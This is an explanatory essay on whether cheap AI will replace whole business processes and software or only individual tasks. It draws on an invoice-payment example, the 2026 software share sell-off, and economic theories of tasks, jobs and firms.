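# Whether AI replaces business processes or only human tasks, and why firms still need software when labour is cheap

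## Tasks, processes, firms and the dispute of 2026

Firms get their work done with people and software. For example, a person reads a supplier's bill, a program compares it with the order, and a database stores the result. AI models can now do much of the people's work and also write the programs, so it is no longer clear how much of this arrangement firms will still need. Some people expect cheap AI to take over entire business processes and make much business software unnecessary. Others expect it to take over individual tasks, while firms and the procedures built into their software persist. In the first weeks of 2026, the dispute reached the stock market, and a large sell-off of software shares brought it to public attention.

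Much of the dispute depends on what AI is supposed to replace. A task is one piece of work that a manager can give to a person or a machine, such as reading an invoice. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. A business process is a linked series of tasks, rules and handovers that produces a result, such as paying a supplier. Most processes run through several people's jobs. A firm is the organisation that runs the processes, employs the people, owns the equipment and signs the contracts. Its managers choose which results to pursue.

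*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) defines process automation as assigning at least one task, or at least one link between two tasks, to a machine. By that definition, an office automates its payments when it buys a scanner that reads invoices, and again when it installs a program that forwards each scanned invoice to the right approver. A firm can therefore automate a process for decades and still employ people in every part of it. But those who say that AI will replace processes mean that a machine will do the work from beginning to end, including the cases that go wrong.

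### Paying an invoice

Suppose a furniture maker orders 100 drums of varnish at $200 each. Four arrive leaking, so the warehouse accepts 96, but the supplier bills $20,000 for all 100. Almost every organisation deals with bills like this one. *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000), a guide for US federal agencies from GAO, the federal government's auditor, divides a purchase into five steps: an official authorises the order, someone receives and accepts the goods, the invoice arrives, officials approve and authorise payment, and the agency pays.

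First, a clerk types the invoice's details into the accounts, or a scanning program reads them in. The *Accounts Payable Guide* (2021) from the Washington State Auditor's Office advises local governments to standardise how staff enter invoice numbers, down to punctuation and capital letters, because most accounting software looks for duplicate bills by comparing that one field.

The next step is the three-way match, which compares the order, the delivery record and the invoice. A programmer can write this rule in a line or two. In *ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting financial risk in purchasing and payment records, a purchase subject to the three-way match passes only if the three amounts agree within a tolerance, and a payment that clears before the goods arrive counts as a violation. The varnish order and the invoice are both for $20,000, but the delivery is worth 96 × $200,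 or $19,200. If the furniture maker tolerates a gap of 2 per cent, or $400, the software holds the bill because the gap is $800.

Somebody now has to find out what happened, which may mean calling the warehouse and the supplier, then waiting for a credit note. The Washington auditors warn that invoices with discrepancies often become overdue and take up much staff time, as clerks repeatedly chase other departments or the vendor. In the traditional federal procedure, staff adjusted the bill to what the agency had received and accepted. By the same rule, the furniture maker owes $19,200.

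In the federal version, approval takes two steps. An official in the unit that ordered or received the goods confirms that they arrived and met the specification. A separate officer then authorises the payment and can be personally liable if it is improper. The Washington auditors recommend a list of approvers with a dollar limit for each, and advise offices not to circulate it widely because a forger could use it. After approval, the office pays the bill and records the payment. Under the US Department of Commerce's *Standard Accounts Payable Business Rules*, staff who enter an invoice link it to the order and, for goods, to the receipt already in the financial system. They schedule the payment once the programme office has approved the bill.

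Each step combines human work, rules and shared records, in very different proportions:

| Step | Labour | Rules | Shared records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Reading the invoice and keying it in | Number format; duplicate warning | Supplier file |
| Match | Almost none if the figures agree | Agreement within a tolerance | Order; delivery record |
| Resolve mismatches | Calls, emails, judgement about who is right | A hold on payment until someone settles the gap | Corrected delivery record; credit note |
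| Approve | Confirming that the goods were right | Dollar limits; who may approve what | List of approvers |
| Pay | Comparing the payment run with the approved list | Due dates; discount terms | Supplier's bank details |
| Record | Reconciling the bank account | Which account to charge | General ledger |

Matching consists almost entirely of applying rules. A cheap worker of any kind would save the most in resolving mismatches, which is nearly all labour. Recording produces the entries that everyone else depends on.

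Wherever an office has enough staff, the Washington auditors want different people to authorise payments, record them, handle the money or goods, and reconcile the bank account. A clerk who processes invoices should not be able to add a supplier to the supplier file, because a dishonest clerk could then invent a supplier and pay it. Separating these roles is one of the most important rules, and it applies across the steps, so a single worker who did all six without error would still break it.

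The rules that decide what happens next in a process, such as the tolerance and the approval limits, are its business logic. A system of record is the database that a firm treats as the authoritative account of its money, staff, customers or stock. Business software, such as accounting, payroll and customer systems, records a firm's transactions and applies its rules. *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (2021) describes how one purchase leaves entries in several connected tables in the software of SAP, a German company that supplies many large firms. These tables include one for purchase requisitions and another for order documents.

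Firms need these systems because of the volume of work. *A Systematic Literature Review on Process-Aware Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the 2018 purchasing log of a multinational paint and coatings company in the Netherlands, which covers 251,734 order items, about 1.6 million recorded events (roughly six per item), 42 kinds of activity and 627 users. The users could keep track of one another's work only because they wrote to the same records. GAO had noted in 2000 that certifying officers could no longer look at every invoice, so they relied on the systems, controls and staff that processed them. Oversight had shifted from checking payments to checking the system.

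Much business logic sits outside the software, in policy documents and people's heads. This matters for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a series of steps with software tools and little or no human direction between them. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' errors back to their instructions, describes an agent checking a $45,000 bill from a consulting company. The written procedure treats anything under $50,000 as routine. Since October 2024 the firm's policy has required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. The supplier's record carried a flag for procurement review, which the agent did not act on because the procedure did not mention it. Procurement's approval was still pending on the order, but the agent passed the match because the amounts agreed. All its queries worked and it followed its instructions,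 yet the bill did not get the required review. One case gives no failure rate, and a new clerk with the same document might well have made the same mistake.

### Two kinds of cheap labour

People on both sides of the dispute use "cheap labour" to mean different things. It can mean low-wage people, as when a firm sends its invoices to lower-paid clerks in another country (offshoring), or it can mean low-priced AI work. The two look alike to the furniture maker, since either could read the bill and write to the supplier about the leaking drums. This likeness tempts people to draw conclusions about AI agents from low-wage clerks, because firms have decades of experience with the clerks and very little with the agents.

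The comparison between cheap labour and cheap AI is imperfect. A low-wage clerk lowers the cost of handling invoices but not the cost of writing a program to process them. A cheap AI model lowers both, because it can also write the program. Low-wage programmers are a closer comparison, and software exporters in India sell their work worldwide. How well evidence about cheap labour applies to cheap AI therefore depends on which workers and what kind of work it covers.

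The word "survive" needs similar care because it covers three separate questions. The first is whether jobs survive, such as whether the furniture maker still pays someone to handle invoices. The second is whether software survives, meaning that a program still holds the order, applies the tolerance and posts the payment, rather than an AI model dealing with each bill as it comes. The third is whether today's software companies survive. The furniture maker might still use a program for all these tasks but stop paying its present supplier, because its own staff built a replacement in a few weeks with an AI coding tool.

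Almost any combination of answers to the three questions is possible. If agents follow up on the mismatches while the accounting system stays in place, clerks lose work and the software company may gain some. If every firm writes its own programs, there is more software than before, but the established vendors are in trouble. Much of the commentary in early 2026 moved between the questions as if answering one settled the others.

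### The fall in software shares

A modest product release set off the commentary. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, had introduced Claude Cowork in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic debuts Claude Cowork plugins to help users automate more tasks* (2026) describes it as a tool that performs multistep tasks in a user's file folders and web browser. On 30 January the company added plugins. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* offered eleven that its staff had built and used, including plugins for sales, finance, marketing and legal work such as reviewing documents and flagging risks.

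Anthropic's *How to build a plugin from scratch in Claude Cowork* defines a plugin as a group of files that can teach Claude a specific job, with the firm's methods, workflows and connections to its tools. The Washington auditors similarly advise clerks to write a desk manual so that somebody else could step in. Anthropic describes the sales plugin as connecting Claude to the firm's customer database, so the plugin reads from a system of record that the firm already has, and nothing in the release replaced such systems.

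Investors reacted to where AI seemed to be heading. Zahn (2026) reported for ABC News, in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, that on Tuesday 3 February shares in Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each lost more than 15 per cent, and those of the owner of LexisNexis, a legal and data-analytics business, fell by more than a tenth. Thomson Reuters owns the legal database Westlaw, and investors feared that a plugin might do work for which lawyers now pay the company. Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI's path*, reported that Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, wrote that sales, marketing or finance might follow legal technology. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already described AI that takes on tasks lasting days or weeks and works through them alone, "in the way a smart employee would".

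Investors also worried that firms would use AI to build their own applications more cheaply than they could buy them, according to a later Reuters report, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). In that case firms would still use software but buy less of it from software companies. Investors who expected this had the opposite view of software's future from those who expected AI to do the work directly, but both groups sold the same shares.

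The best single figure for the fall comes from Singh and Ahmed, who reported for Reuters on 5 February 2026 that the S&P 500 software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in market value since 28 January, over seven straight sessions of decline. The index covers only S&P 500 companies, so it leaves out smaller and foreign firms. Other published figures differ because they cover other dates or companies. That same morning, Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026) had put the loss at more than $800 billion over six sessions, before a further drop of 4.6 per cent that day. Ford and Reinicke arrived at almost $1 trillion by counting the companies in an iShares software fund. Five days later, Edwards (2026), *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull market*, put the loss at $2 trillion.

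The plugins also cannot fully explain the losses, which began on 28 January, two days before Anthropic released them. Investors had already been leaving the sector. Advisor Perspectives (2026), citing Goldman Sachs data, reported that hedge funds' net exposure to software had fallen from a peak of 18 per cent in 2023 to a record low of under 3 per cent by 3 February. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson, an investment bank, told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices also created momentum and led other people to sell.

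The sell-off soon spread to companies that sell people's time. Shares of Indian IT exporters fell 6.3 per cent on 4 February, and Infosys, one of the largest, fell 7.3 per cent, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. In Japan the staffing agency Recruit lost 9 per cent. Investors evidently thought that cheap AI work threatened companies selling human labour as well as those selling software. Lenders to software firms also suffered. Ford and Reinicke report that more than $17.7 billion of American technology companies' loans dropped to distressed prices within four weeks.

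The sell-off was not a response to lost sales. Ford and Reinicke noted that neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce, two of the leading vendors, had missed its earnings figures or told investors that it was losing customers to AI. Analysts were raising their forecasts, and expected profits at the software and services companies in the S&P 500 to grow 19 per cent in 2026, up from 16 per cent a few months before. Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs pointed out that good near-term results could show resilience but would often be insufficient to disprove a long-term risk. He was right, but the fall in share prices did not prove the risk either. A share price is a guess about profits many years off, so the fall was evidence only of what investors had come to fear. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea behind the sell-off "illogical", and several investors in software soon said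 much the same.

The index kept falling until April, when it was more than 26 per cent below its late January level. It then recovered, and in early October Jose found it up 5 per cent for the year, at its highest since November 2025. *Software companies' shares survive the AI retreat* (Herbert, 2026), a *Financial Times* article that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, reports that by late November the index was slightly down for the year again and the heavy selling had moved to chipmakers.

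The recovery was uneven. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had gained 72 and 89 per cent since January. Salesforce and Adobe were each down by more than 30 per cent, and Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, was down by 58 per cent. Investors who had sold the sector as a block in February were now judging it company by company. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Reuters that the real test could come in the second half of 2027, when more data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional software firms.

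## The view that AI will replace whole processes and much business software

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known statement of the view behind the sell-off more than a year before it happened. In December 2024 he told the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner, on their podcast, that the age of agents is "probably where they'll all collapse", referring to business applications. In the transcript in Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?*, he describes these applications as "essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic". CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the things a program can do to a stored record. On this description, an accounting system is a set of tables, rules for changing them, and screens on which people make the changes.

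Nadella expected the collapse to come in two stages. First, the business logic would move out of the applications and into agents, which would update whatever databases the work required, whoever had made them. The furniture maker would still have its accounting system, but an agent would work in it. Firms would then have little reason to stay with a particular database and would "start replacing the back ends". This second stage is much more radical, because the furniture maker would move its orders and ledger to wherever storage was cheapest, and the accounting vendor would lose a customer.

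### Screens and seats

The argument starts from how vendors designed their products. Microsoft writes in an essay for business customers that for 30 years enterprise software had to suit a human user, so every feature had to be easy to find and every workflow easy to learn. A clerk needs a form with labelled boxes, a list of overdue bills and a warning in red, but an AI agent can query the underlying tables without any of these.

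Nadella gave an example in an interview at Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, published as Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026). Microsoft 365, the company's office suite, keeps a firm's emails, meetings and documents in a database. For years only Microsoft's own programs could use it, but Microsoft has now opened it to agents. Nadella said he could ask an agent to go through last week's design meetings and propose changes to the program they were about. The agent does this without anyone having to open the meeting software or copy anything across.

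If people stop looking at the screens, vendors lose revenue, because most sell licences per user, or "seat". Suppose the furniture maker pays $100 a month for each of the 40 people who log in to its accounting system, including clerks, warehouse staff and the managers who approve bills. That comes to $48,000 a year. If an agent does the clerks' work and managers approve bills by answering a message, perhaps ten people still need a login. The vendor then earns $12,000 a year, though the system holds as many records as before.

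Per-user pricing can cause trouble for vendors even when the number of users holds up. *Software is Dead?!* (2026), an analysis by the investment firm Activant, gives the example of GitLab, which sells tools to programmers. With AI helping to write the code, the average GitLab user was releasing software 35 to 45 per cent more often, yet the company's revenue was growing at its slowest rate since it went public. The obvious remedy is to charge for what agents use. Nadella admits that Microsoft set a per-user price for its own coding assistant before it understood how heavily agents would use it, and he expects vendors to combine subscriptions with charges for consumption.

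### Paying for the varnish without an invoice

Many steps in a process exist only because one person has to pass work to another. Messer (2026) gives the example of sales forecasts in *AI isn’t changing how companies work. It’s changing what a company is*. Salespeople enter their projections, managers interpret them, and everyone joins a call to negotiate a number they know is partly for show. Messer, who co-founded an AI company, would have a system study buyers' behaviour directly and would drop the call. He wants firms to question every requirement, delete steps and simplify what is left before they automate anything.

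The varnish purchase shows how far this can go. The supplier sends a bill because its accounting system cannot write to the furniture maker's, so one firm prints the figures and the other types them back in. But the furniture maker already knows that it ordered 100 drums at $200 and accepted 96, so it can work out that it owes $19,200 before any bill arrives. In a thorough redesign, an agent reads the order and the delivery record as soon as the warehouse accepts the drums, schedules the payment and writes to the supplier about the four that leaked. The firm no longer has to key in an invoice, look for duplicates or run a three-way match. A manager has already approved the order and the warehouse has confirmed the delivery, so a further signature on the bill adds little.

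Ford did much of this in the 1980s. In *Reengineering Work* (1990), the management writer Michael Hammer described how Ford told its suppliers to stop sending invoices. Clerks on the receiving dock checked each delivery against the order in a shared database, and the computer then issued the payment. Hammer reported that Ford cut its North American accounts payable staff of more than 500 by 75 per cent. Its managers had expected a cut of 20 per cent from automating the old procedure.

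The Ford case supports the view in one respect, because most of the saving came from eliminating work. But Ford did this with a database and a simple rule, and it relied more on business software afterwards. AI agents would also do work that Ford's program could not, such as disputing leaking drums with a supplier.

### Forecasts and a fiction

The redesign therefore depends on AI that can handle awkward cases without help. The boldest forecast of that comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", which means by August 2027 at the latest. The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes the passage.

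Suleyman's forecast was about tasks, although the headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) stretched it to "all white-collar work". He has since softened it. In June, *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (Okemwa, 2026) reported him as saying that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months. In the latest version, from 7 December, he predicts that models will exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). This is a weaker claim than automation, because a firm must also decide to hand the work over. If Suleyman is right, the AI needed for the redesign will soon exist, but his forecast does not cover whether firms will rebuild their processes around it.

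The investment research firm CitriniResearch published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026, when software shares had been falling for weeks. It is written as a memo from June 2028 and describes a world in which AI has replaced whole business processes and much business software. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

In the memo, a developer with an AI coding tool can copy the core of a mid-sized software product within weeks. The copy is good enough that an executive facing a $500,000 renewal considers building a replacement. Most firms never build one, because the threat is enough to get a lower price. One procurement manager mentions that he has been talking to OpenAI and renews at a 30 per cent discount. Small products do worse. Investors think systems of record are safe until they notice that these products are licensed per user. When ServiceNow's clients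 lay off 15 per cent of their staff, they cancel 15 per cent of their licences, and ServiceNow responds by cutting its own staff and spending the savings on AI. Other firms do the same. People who have lost their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose sales and put more money into AI to protect their margins, which leads to more job losses. By mid-2028 American unemployment stands at 10.2 per cent.

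Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attacked the economics of this spiral within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes its reply as an accusation of ignorance about macroeconomics. The memo's account of software does not depend on the spiral, and the date it gives for one event has already arrived. In the memo, ServiceNow reports in October 2026 that growth in its net new contracts has slowed from 23 to 14 per cent, and its shares fall 18 per cent.

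The real ServiceNow reported its results on 28 October. Revenue had grown by 20.5 per cent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026* (2026), and managers raised their 2026 target for new AI contracts to $1.7 billion. The shares then dropped by more than 24 per cent, as a Chinese news item, TMTPost's *ServiceNow绩后重挫超24%，拖累美股AI应用软件股下跌*, reported the next day. Investors disliked the company's forecast that growth in contracted revenue would slow from 20.5 to 18.5 per cent. Profit had also missed expectations, though this was because interest income fell and ServiceNow had borrowed to buy a security company. The real slowdown was far milder than the fictional one, but shareholders were more easily alarmed.

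The consulting firm BCG goes furthest and considers a company with no employees, where an AI chief executive sets the strategy and coordinates specialised agents. Its hypothetical example is an insurer that charges half the usual premium and settles claims in minutes. Such a firm would pay for computing instead of wages, and BCG estimates that the cost of using AI models falls about tenfold each year. The firm could copy its agents when demand rose and delete them when it fell. Decisions at the top would reach every agent at once, with what BCG calls "perfect alignment and zero resistance".

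Following instructions in this way can do harm. In *TRACE*, the agent that passed a $45,000 bill without the required review was following out-of-date instructions. An experienced clerk might have known that the policy had changed.

BCG says that no such firm exists and that it does not know whether one will take five years or 15 to appear. It expects the earliest examples in software, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. Investors are mostly backing narrower uses of AI. About half of the AI start-ups in BCG's analysis offer to replace a particular role, and just over a tenth aim at whole teams or departments.

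### The electric motor

BCG advises established companies to stop adding AI to existing processes and to redesign whole workflows around agents, or to start a separate business. People who give this advice often cite the history of factory electrification. The economic historian Paul David recounted it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity.

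In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and all the shafts and belts turned even when only a few machines were working. Many owners who bought electric motors put them in place of the steam engine, or gave one to each group of machines, and kept the shafts. This saved some power, but the larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others.

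This took about four decades. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical drive in American factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s, by which time motors provided more than half.

Those who expect whole processes to disappear use this history to explain why AI has not yet changed most firms much. They compare a company that gives each clerk an AI assistant to a factory that only swapped its steam engine for an electric motor. Messer calls this "decoration". On this reading, screens and handovers are like the shafts and belts that carried power around the factory, which had no use once each machine had its own motor. Nadella gives a small example from Microsoft, where one team managed relations with more than 500 fibre-network operators, largely by answering emails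 about cut cables and repairs. The team built a system of AI agents to do this and then asked for more computing power instead of more staff, though people still have to mend the cables.

Sceptics cite the same history because the change took 40 years. According to David, owners were slow to electrify partly because their old plants still worked and scrapping them would have been unprofitable. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) similarly argues that no laboratory milestone in AI will suddenly put everyone out of work and that much adaptation lies ahead. Sceptics can add that the electrified factory still had its lathes and looms. The two sides disagree about whether business software is more like the belts or the lathes, and the history cannot settle it.

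The comparison with electrification is a better guide to who might change first than to how long the change will take. A firm can rewrite a program without replacing a building, and AI makes the rewriting cheaper, so 40 years is probably too long. But the firm still has to retrain staff and renegotiate contracts with suppliers. David found that electrification went fastest in expanding industries, which were building new plants anyway. By that precedent, newly founded companies should run whole processes with agents well before the furniture maker does.

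### What the holders concede

An agent still needs records to read and rules to follow. Without one agreed record of the order and the delivery, the furniture maker's agent cannot work out that the firm owes $19,200. If nobody has fixed the tolerance and the approval limits, the agent may hold a bill on Monday and pay an identical one on Thursday. The firm also has to stop any single agent from both adding a supplier and paying it, so some program must enforce each agent's permissions.

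Most holders of the view accept this, and Nadella has moved the furthest. In 2025 he still said in Forward Future's *Satya Nadella on the Future of AI Agents* that a vendor which relied on being the system of record would not last in that form, and that each application would become one of several back ends behind the agents. A year later, when Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* asked whether software was dead, he said "software is alive". He told Latent Space that the data models under business applications were worth keeping and that "my general ledger better be a general ledger". He also wanted to keep the business logic, such as the definitions of sales or margin that firms have built up behind their dashboards.

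His remaining complaint is that vendors sold the data model, the logic and the screens as one product. He thinks they must now separate them and find new ways to charge. His position has changed a lot since 2024, when he said that the logic was "all going to these agents". Microsoft sells both business applications and agents, so it gains from agents that need its databases. The company's essay makes the same separation and keeps all three layers, with screens as the place where people review agents' work. It also advises customers against writing their own replacements for standard products.

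The other proponents of this view make smaller but still substantial concessions. CitriniResearch's narrator admits that business software "wasn't 'dead'", because running a home-made system also costs money. The firm without employees that BCG describes would still need data stores, customer systems and payment processors. It would also need human founders to sign for it, because no jurisdiction recognises an AI as a legal person.

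With these concessions, the claim is narrower but still significant. Fewer people would log in to business software, vendors would sell fewer user licences and lose bargaining power, and some steps would disappear, as invoices did at Ford. Clerks could lose most of their work in the process even if the firm kept its ledger. Why jobs might nonetheless stay intact, and how well agents do when tested on whole processes, are separate questions.

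Some people still defend Nadella's second stage, in which firms replace the databases as well. Activant describes how it could happen. Anthropic and OpenAI are connecting their assistants to every important business system. If all office work moved into one assistant, its maker would see which records and features its agents used, and could then move the data into its own database. If a firm instead used 20 competing agents, Activant expects the company that kept the records to grow stronger, because all 20 agents would need a common record.

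Something like the second stage has begun in computer security. Splunk sells software that collects logs of activity on a firm's computers. Activant reports that security teams now put the raw logs in cheap storage and run newer detection tools on them. But logs are among the easiest records to move, because nobody changes them later. An unpaid bill changes whenever someone disputes, corrects or approves it, and the system that holds it has to control who may do each.

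## The view that AI takes over tasks while firms and jobs persist

Many economists accept that AI will do much office work but still expect offices to employ people. They argue that an employer pays for a whole job, while AI takes over parts of it. Even Dario Amodei, who had spent a year warning of white-collar job losses, said in May 2026 that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Joshua Gans asks when that remaining tenth becomes a better job and when the employer needs fewer people.

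### The task model

Economists usually study automation task by task. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators did a lot of routine work. A task was non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to write them as a program. Their model of production is a single equation, with β between 0 and 1:

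output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (non-routine labour)^β

Computers and routine labour share a bracket in the model because either can replace the other. The bracket multiplies non-routine labour, so each extra computer makes an hour of non-routine work worth more. As computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them, pay for routine work falls, and some workers move into non-routine work. At the furniture maker, the accounting system takes over the three-way match and the clerk spends more time on bills that fail it. Autor and colleagues listed responding to discrepancies among the kinds of work that computers would make more in demand.

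American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model. Routine work declined from the 1970s, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. The model explained 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards graduates, and almost half of that came from changes in the work done within occupations that kept the same name.

Workers may still lose even if their jobs persist. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, separate a displacement effect, when machines take over tasks, from a reinstatement effect, when firms create new tasks for people. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, measured both effects across 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016. Where automation took over 10 per cent of a group's tasks, the group's wages fell 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell 8.2 per cent. Where new tasks added 10 per cent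 to a group's tasks, relative wages rose 8.5 per cent and hours rose 26 per cent. The period ends before large language models, so these figures concern older software and robots.

AI can now do some of the tasks that Autor and colleagues classed as non-routine, such as reading handwriting on cheques and driving through city traffic. It learns from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. If jobs survive, it will have to be for a reason other than the difficulty of their individual tasks.

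In June 2025 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan wrote, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers were growing. He suspected that the model of jobs as bundles of tasks was incomplete. The economist Luis Garicano told an audience at Princeton that radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The list of tested tasks was therefore probably too short, which is part of Narayanan's point, since people rarely manage to list everything a job involves.

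### Weak and strong bundles

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano argues that labour markets price whole jobs, so AI's effect on a job depends on how hard it is to separate one task from the rest. If separation is easy, the bundle of tasks is weak, and AI takes over the task and the job narrows. If separation is hard, the bundle is strong, and AI helps a person who still sells the whole service.

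Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks, because customers could book flights and hotels online without losing much. Employment at American agencies is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com years. The agents who remain sell planning and luxury trips. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025, though part of that rise may come from low earners leaving.

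Accounting contains both kinds of job. A 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the chance of automating accountants and auditors at 94 per cent. America still has 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 5 per cent growth by 2034. An accountant applies tax law to a particular client, signs the audit and can be held liable if it is wrong. The bureau projects a 6 per cent fall for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. The furniture maker's invoice clerk belongs to this second group, so the theory gives much less reason to expect that clerk's job to last than the job of the firm's auditor.

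Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, model the distinction with two tasks. In a weak bundle, AI does one task by itself and a person does the other. Workers then lose out if demand for the product is inelastic, meaning lower prices bring in few extra sales. In a strong bundle, the firm cannot reassign the tasks separately, so the person stays.

Pedro Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* gives four reasons why tasks stay together in a strong bundle: the cost of coordinating them, the damage that poor work on one does to the rest, the expertise each demands, and what a worker learns from one task that helps with the next. Garicano's list overlaps with this one.

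Coordination is the easiest to see. A customer may call about a trivial fault and turn out to have a serious problem with the account. Garicano's co-author Yanhui Wu spent time with a customer-service firm in Hangzhou that had used its own AI model for two years. The firm kept its human agents, partly to notice what callers did not say outright. A manager there told Wu that separating out the routine work would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes" and cost too much.

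Workers can learn things in one task that help them with another. A radiologist who has already spoken to the patient reads the scan better, and a clerk who has handled a supplier's bills for years may know that the supplier replaces leaking drums without argument if someone rings before Friday. An AI agent with access to the same emails might learn this too, so learning on the job protects the job only where what the worker learns is never recorded.

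Garicano adds the problem of blame. If an AI drafts a document that a person then signs, and the document turns out to be wrong, it is hard to tell which of them was at fault. Banks, regulators and clients want somebody to be accountable for the whole thing.

Expertise fits awkwardly in Serôdio's list, because it does more to determine who gains than to keep a job's tasks together. Gans explains this using work by David Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over a clerk's simple bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and wages can rise while employment falls. If it takes over the hardest part, more people can do the job, so wages can fall while employment rises.

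### The O-ring calculation

Serôdio's point about poor work spoiling the rest comes from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Kremer named the theory after the O-rings on the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components and exploded because that one kind failed. He defined a worker's skill, q, as the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after the worker has done the task. A q of 0.95 can mean a 95 per cent chance of doing the task perfectly and a 5 per cent chance of ruining the product. With capital left out, expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together.

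If the value of a process is the product of the quality of its steps, five steps at 0.95 each give 0.95^5, or 0.774, so nearly a quarter of the value is lost although every step looks reliable. If AI raises four of the steps to 0.99 while a person still does the fifth at 0.95, the total rises to 0.913.

The person's skill is worth more now that AI has raised the other four steps from 0.95 to 0.99. Improving the fifth step from 0.95 to 0.97 used to add 0.02 × 0.95^4, or 0.0163. It now adds 0.02 × 0.99^4, or 0.0192, which is 18 per cent more. Kremer used this logic to explain why firms with good workers in most posts bid the most for a good worker in the last one.

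Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's time, since a worker who hands one task to a machine can spend longer on the others. Suppose someone has ten hours for five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the five qualities. Spending two hours on each task gives 2^5, or 32. If a machine then does one task at quality 1, the worker has two and a half hours for each of the other four. Output rises to 2.5^4 × 1, or about 39, even though the machine does its task half as well as the worker did. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another in this way, the usual measures of exposure to AI, which add up the automatable tasks in a job, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

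The size of the gain depends on the assumption that quality can keep rising without limit as a worker spends more time on a task. In Kremer's model, quality (q) cannot exceed 1, so a person already at 0.95 has little to gain from extra hours. A lawyer may use a spare afternoon to find a better strategy, but a clerk who spends twice as long on an invoice will rarely handle it twice as well. The effect should therefore be strongest in open-ended work.

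Workers can become more valuable and still lose their jobs. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, gives the example of a firm where ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can now make ten a day and customers buy no more calculators than before, the firm keeps one worker. If lower prices bring in enough new customers, the firm may hire more workers.

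The number of tasks in the job matters too. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker has 19 other tasks, the firm still has to pay them, but if the task is the last one done by a human, the firm saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who do research, analysis, presentations and client work, although standard exposure scores rate the consultants as more exposed.

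### Why firms hire people

Bundling explains why tasks form jobs, but not why a firm employs someone to do the job when it could buy the same bundle from a contractor. Ronald Coase explained in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each piece of work. When those costs exceed the cost of directing an employee, the work moves inside the firm.

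Herbert Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951) compares sales contracts with employment contracts. A sales contract fixes in advance exactly what the seller will do and the price. An employment contract fixes the pay and a range of acceptable work, and the employer chooses from that range later, once it is clear what the firm needs. The less an employer can foresee, the more valuable it is to be able to choose later. A furniture maker, for example, cannot list in January every way a delivery might go wrong in June, so it pays a clerk a monthly wage and asks the clerk to ring the supplier when drums arrive leaking.

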